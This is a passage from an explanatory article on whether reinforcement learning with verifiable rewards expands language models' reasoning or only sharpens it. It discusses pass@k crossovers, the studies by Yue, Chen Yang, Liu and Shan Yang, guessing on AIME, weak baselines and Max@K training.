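(reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

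If two of eight answers to a problem are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, no answer is reinforced. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight includes a right answer only about 8% of the time. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve sometimes.

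### One attempt or many

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the problems in a test gives

pass@k = mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves them with probabilities 0.30 and 0.05, and the trained model with probabilities 0.90 and 0.

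| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Training appears to make the model much better when measured by pass@1 but much worse when measured by pass@64. However, a low pass@64 doesn't show whether the model has lost an ability or now succeeds only rarely. If the trained model solved the second problem once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@64 would be only 0.53, but its pass@5,000 would be above 0.99.

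Researchers estimate pass@k from n sampled answers, c of them right, as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If only one of 128 answers is right, the estimate for that problem is k/128. The problem then adds almost nothing to pass@1 but counts as fully solved in pass@128, so a single lucky answer can greatly affect the results at large k.

### Where the curves cross

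*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, it used six benchmarks and mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.1 8B. It also tested programming and problems with images, and usually sampled 128, 256 or 1,024 answers per problem.

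The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models typically caught up after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves and tested it at several stages (all scores are percentages):

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
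|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 training steps, which hardly changed pass@256. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4.

Yue and colleagues say that the base models overtake the trained models on every benchmark, which is a little too strong. In their comparison of six training algorithms, all six were ahead of the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, and three were ahead on Omni-MATH. These leads are at most 1.2 points, so they may be noise.

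On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a published extract from a programming benchmark, the trained model lost four problems and gained one. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't add new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on the reasoning of a stronger one, raised the whole curve.

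A trained model also varies its answers less than the base model, which might explain the crossing by itself. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better with many attempts but still fell short of the base model.

### Are the crossings real?

Two noisy curves can cross by chance. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, used a paired comparison with a confidence band for the whole difference curve. A crossing counts only if the band lies above zero at some number of attempts, k, and below zero at a larger one. Separate error bars for each k can't establish a crossing, because the estimates all reuse the same answers.

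Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, at the usual limits on answer length. Only one met the criterion, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for testing several models. The other crossings may still be real, since 1,000 problems may be too few to confirm a small loss.

The limit on answer length also affected the verdict. An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, and base models run out more often. These are the results for DeepScaleR, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 problems:

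| Token limit | Base answers that ran out | Trained answers that ran out | Crossing within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| about 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, but not certified by the band |
| about 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Certified by the band |

On 1,060 new competition problems with the highest limit, both 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss at up to 128 attempts. Yang also trained a small model in four ways with GRPO and sampled up to 4,096 answers per problem. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind.

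In the models that did fall behind, the loss came from a few problems. For example, the base model solved two of the AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. About 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve dropped to zero correct attempts after training, and they account for the whole deficit at large k. On these problems, the trained model usually gave the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake.

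Such a split lowers pass@k even if the average chance of success stays the same. If the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, its pass@64 is 96%. If training raises one to 10% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 is still 5%, but pass@64 falls to 50%. As with steering vectors, losses on particular inputs don't show up in the average.

### Must every gain have a price?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, published in October, proves that under certain assumptions any gain in pass@1 lowers the chance of success on some problem. In Liu's model, the language model picks one of several strategies at random and applies it. If wⱼ is the probability of picking strategy j, and qₓⱼ is the chance that this strategy solves problem x, then

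pₓ = Σ wⱼ qₓⱼ, summed over all strategies j

Training multiplies each wⱼ by exp(τfⱼ), where fⱼ is strategy j's average success over all problems and τ grows as training continues. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The two-problem example fits this model. Suppose strategy A solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, while strategy B solves the second 7.5% of the time and never solves the first. A base model that picks A a third of the time and B otherwise solves the first problem with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.05. Training favours A because its average success rate is much higher, so these probabilities approach 0.90 and 0.

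The key assumption, exclusive specialization, is that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. The probabilities of the strategies add up to 1, so making one more likely makes another less likely, and the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that depend on that other strategy. A second assumption, fine coverage, is that the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. If both hold, the base model must overtake the trained one at some number of attempts.

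Without exclusive specialization, there may be no loss at all. Liu gives an example with three problems and three strategies:

| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 96% | 100% |

Each strategy is the best one for some problem. But moving weight to strategy 3, with 60% of it coming from strategy 1 and 40% from strategy 2, improves the second and third problems and leaves the first unchanged. Without fine coverage, some problem may get worse, but the curves don't have to cross.

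The paper's claim that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" goes further than its theorem. The theorem assumes that how well each strategy works is fixed in advance, which rules out learning a new strategy or getting better at an old one. It also assumes that strategies are chosen with the same probabilities for every problem, whereas a real model's choice can depend on the problem. Liu shows that if each problem had its own probabilities, idealised training would never reduce performance on any problem. Real models probably fall between these two cases. The theorem gives a plausible reason for losses but doesn't prove that a particular model must have them.

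Liu's check against published results adds little because it may not be independent evidence. It uses a curve on which GRPO gains 14.9 points at one attempt and loses 0.8 points at 256 attempts, the same differences that Yue and colleagues found on Omni-MATH after 150 steps.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

In *What Outcome RL Buys* (October 2026), Shan Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from, which already wrote long reasoning before answering. The study divides each gain in pass@1 into finishing (answering before the tokens run out), reliability (being right once finished) and reach (solving problems the base model can't).

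Leaving reach aside, pass@1 is the share of answers that finish times the accuracy of those that do. Suppose training raises the share that finish from 50% to 80% and their accuracy from 60% to 65%. Pass@1 rises from 30% to 52%, and the 22 points divide as follows:

finishing = (0.80 − 0.50) × 0.65 = 19.5 points

reliability = 0.50 × (0.65 − 0.60) = 2.5 points

The split depends slightly on which change comes first. In the other order, finishing gets 18 points and reliability 4.

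With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change between the base and trained models came from whether they finished their answers. Much of that was because the base models could solve the problems but needed more tokens. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

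Shan Yang also tested each model at the token limit used in its own training. These are the average gains on physics problems, in percentage points:

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose base often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 whose base nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the trained model did the same. It added 0.3 points on average, and at most 2.1 points for any model on any of four test sets. Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that solves it 10% of the time fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Yang therefore checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by resampling or reading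 the answers, and found that only five reflected a real difference in the models' physics.

Because reach is a net measure, a value near zero can also hide changes in both directions. Across 18 of the models, at a limit of about 16,000 tokens, only the trained model solved the problem in 392 cases and only its base did in 457, though chance and unfinished answers explain many of these cases.

Fairly strong evidence suggests that these models gained mainly in finishing and reliability. A model that carries out its reasoning correctly more often is reasoning better in the sense that matters to most users, so "only reliability" understates the gain.

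### Did the base model just guess?

The strongest objection to Yue's conclusion is that a model can succeed by luck when k is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A model that can rule out most of the numbers would need far fewer attempts. On such a test, the base model could catch up by guessing the answers to problems it can't solve.

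*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. The paper compared Qwen2.5 32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is especially useful because the problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

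They also explain why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, so the reward favours correct reasoning on average. But flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer gets the same reward, and they found that much of it remained even on training problems the model nearly always answered correctly.

This evidence has limits. An 8-billion-parameter AI judge checked the reasoning several times for each answer, and the researchers checked some of its hardest cases by hand. If the judge is biased towards fully written-out reasoning, its scores could favour the trained model. The trained model also gained little on MATH-500 and another competition set, and nothing on Minerva.

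Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses, so they read the reasoning for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a lucky guess rarely passes all the tests.

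Guessing probably explains part of the base models' success at hundreds of attempts, particularly on AIME. It is a weaker explanation for the crossings Chen Yang reported at 10 to 60 attempts, since 60 blind guesses would include the correct AIME answer only 6% of the time. Results on short-answer tests should include pass@k both with and without a check of the reasoning.

### Longer training and larger models

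Yue's training runs were short, and a model may need much more training to discover new methods. The main evidence for this view is ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. ProRL limited how far the model could drift from a reference version and periodically reset that reference. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ProRL reported that the trained model reached solutions that sampling from the base model did not, with the largest gains where the base model had done poorly.

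Later tests give this claim some support. A newer version of the ProRL model accounts for two of the five real wins in Shan Yang's check. Yang's definition may also understate the newer model's reach, because it counts a problem only if the base model finished all eight attempts. Including problems that the base model never solved but sometimes left unfinished would raise that reach to 6.7 points. Some of the increase would come only from the newer model finishing its attempts, since base models given 64,000 tokens solved 44% of the problems of this kind that similar trained models had won.

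But a model can learn to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others. ProRL is one of the two small models for which Chen Yang confirmed that the base model solves more problems when both get many attempts. Across the models Shan Yang studied, longer training was barely related to greater reach. Longer training seems able to extend reach to particular problems, but the evidence doesn't show that it generally does so without losses on others.

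None of the trained models in these tests of reach has more than 32 billion parameters, and many have only 1.5 billion, so their results don't establish a limit for frontier systems. Frontier systems solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, but we can't tell from the proofs whether reinforcement learning, other training or a huge number of attempts produced them. The confirmed crossings in two 1.5-billion-parameter models also didn't appear in the two 7-billion-parameter models, so we would be guessing if we assumed they occur in far larger systems.

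### Baselines that score too low

Some reported gains may be too large because researchers measured the starting model badly. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported lower baseline scores than other evaluations of the same models. In several cases the trained model scored below the properly measured baseline. Fixing the prompt, the sampling settings or the way a program extracts the answer might therefore have raised scores as much as the training did.

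One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, from about 49%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) had measured the same starting model at 64.3%. Against that baseline, the gain would be only about 6 points.

That comparison isn't fair either, because better settings might also raise the trained model's score. A reader made this point under the forum version of the critique, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. The critics agreed that testing every model in the same way would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew, the papers' trained models hadn't been released. The critique shows that the papers gave too little evidence for their gains, but it doesn't show that the training did nothing.

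Hochlehnert and colleagues tested released models under the same conditions. They found that reinforcement learning brought little or no significant improvement to small models already trained on a stronger model's outputs. On AIME 2024, random variation in the sampled answers could by itself exceed the reported gains. Reinforcement learning helped ordinary base models more.

Reported scores for trained models can also be too high. Open-RS3, a small trained model, had a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024, but Tu and colleagues measured 30.9%. Other reported scores were too low, one of them by 6.4 points, so the errors don't all make training look better than it is.

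### One answer or many attempts with a checker

Pass@1, measured at the token limit the product will use, is the right metric for someone who asks a chatbot a question and reads one answer. Its one serious gap is that "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Tu and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason left 103 factual questions unanswered, compared with 1,136 for an ordinary chat model. On the questions both answered, the reasoning model was slightly less accurate, at 10.0% against 12.5%. Fine-tuning on worked examples had much the same effect, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. An evaluation for this use should report wrong answers and refusals separately.

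Pass@k suits a system that can make many attempts and recognise a correct one, for example by running a program's tests or checking a formal proof. The developer should set k to the number of attempts the system can make, since a lead at 1,024 attempts doesn't help a system limited to ten. Without a checker, pass@k overstates how useful the model is. In the two-problem example, 64 attempts by the base model at the second problem would produce about three right answers and 61 wrong ones, and the user could not tell which were right.

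Developers can also train models directly to succeed within many attempts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that rewards an answer for how much it improves on the best of K − 1 others. A right answer then receives an average reward of (1 − p)^(K−1), the chance that all the others are wrong, before a correction that reduces noise. With K = 8, that is 0.08 for the problem the base model solves 30% of the time and 0.70 for the one it solves 5% of the time, so training reinforces a right answer to the harder problem much more strongly. The paper's version raised pass@256 by 5.2% on one small model and 2.4% on another, compared with an earlier method with the same aim.

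A developer who has a checker can also use both models. In the two-problem example, one attempt by the trained model followed by up to 63 by the base model would solve 98% of the problems, the same share as 64 attempts by the base model alone. The trained model's single attempt would solve the first problem 90% of the time.
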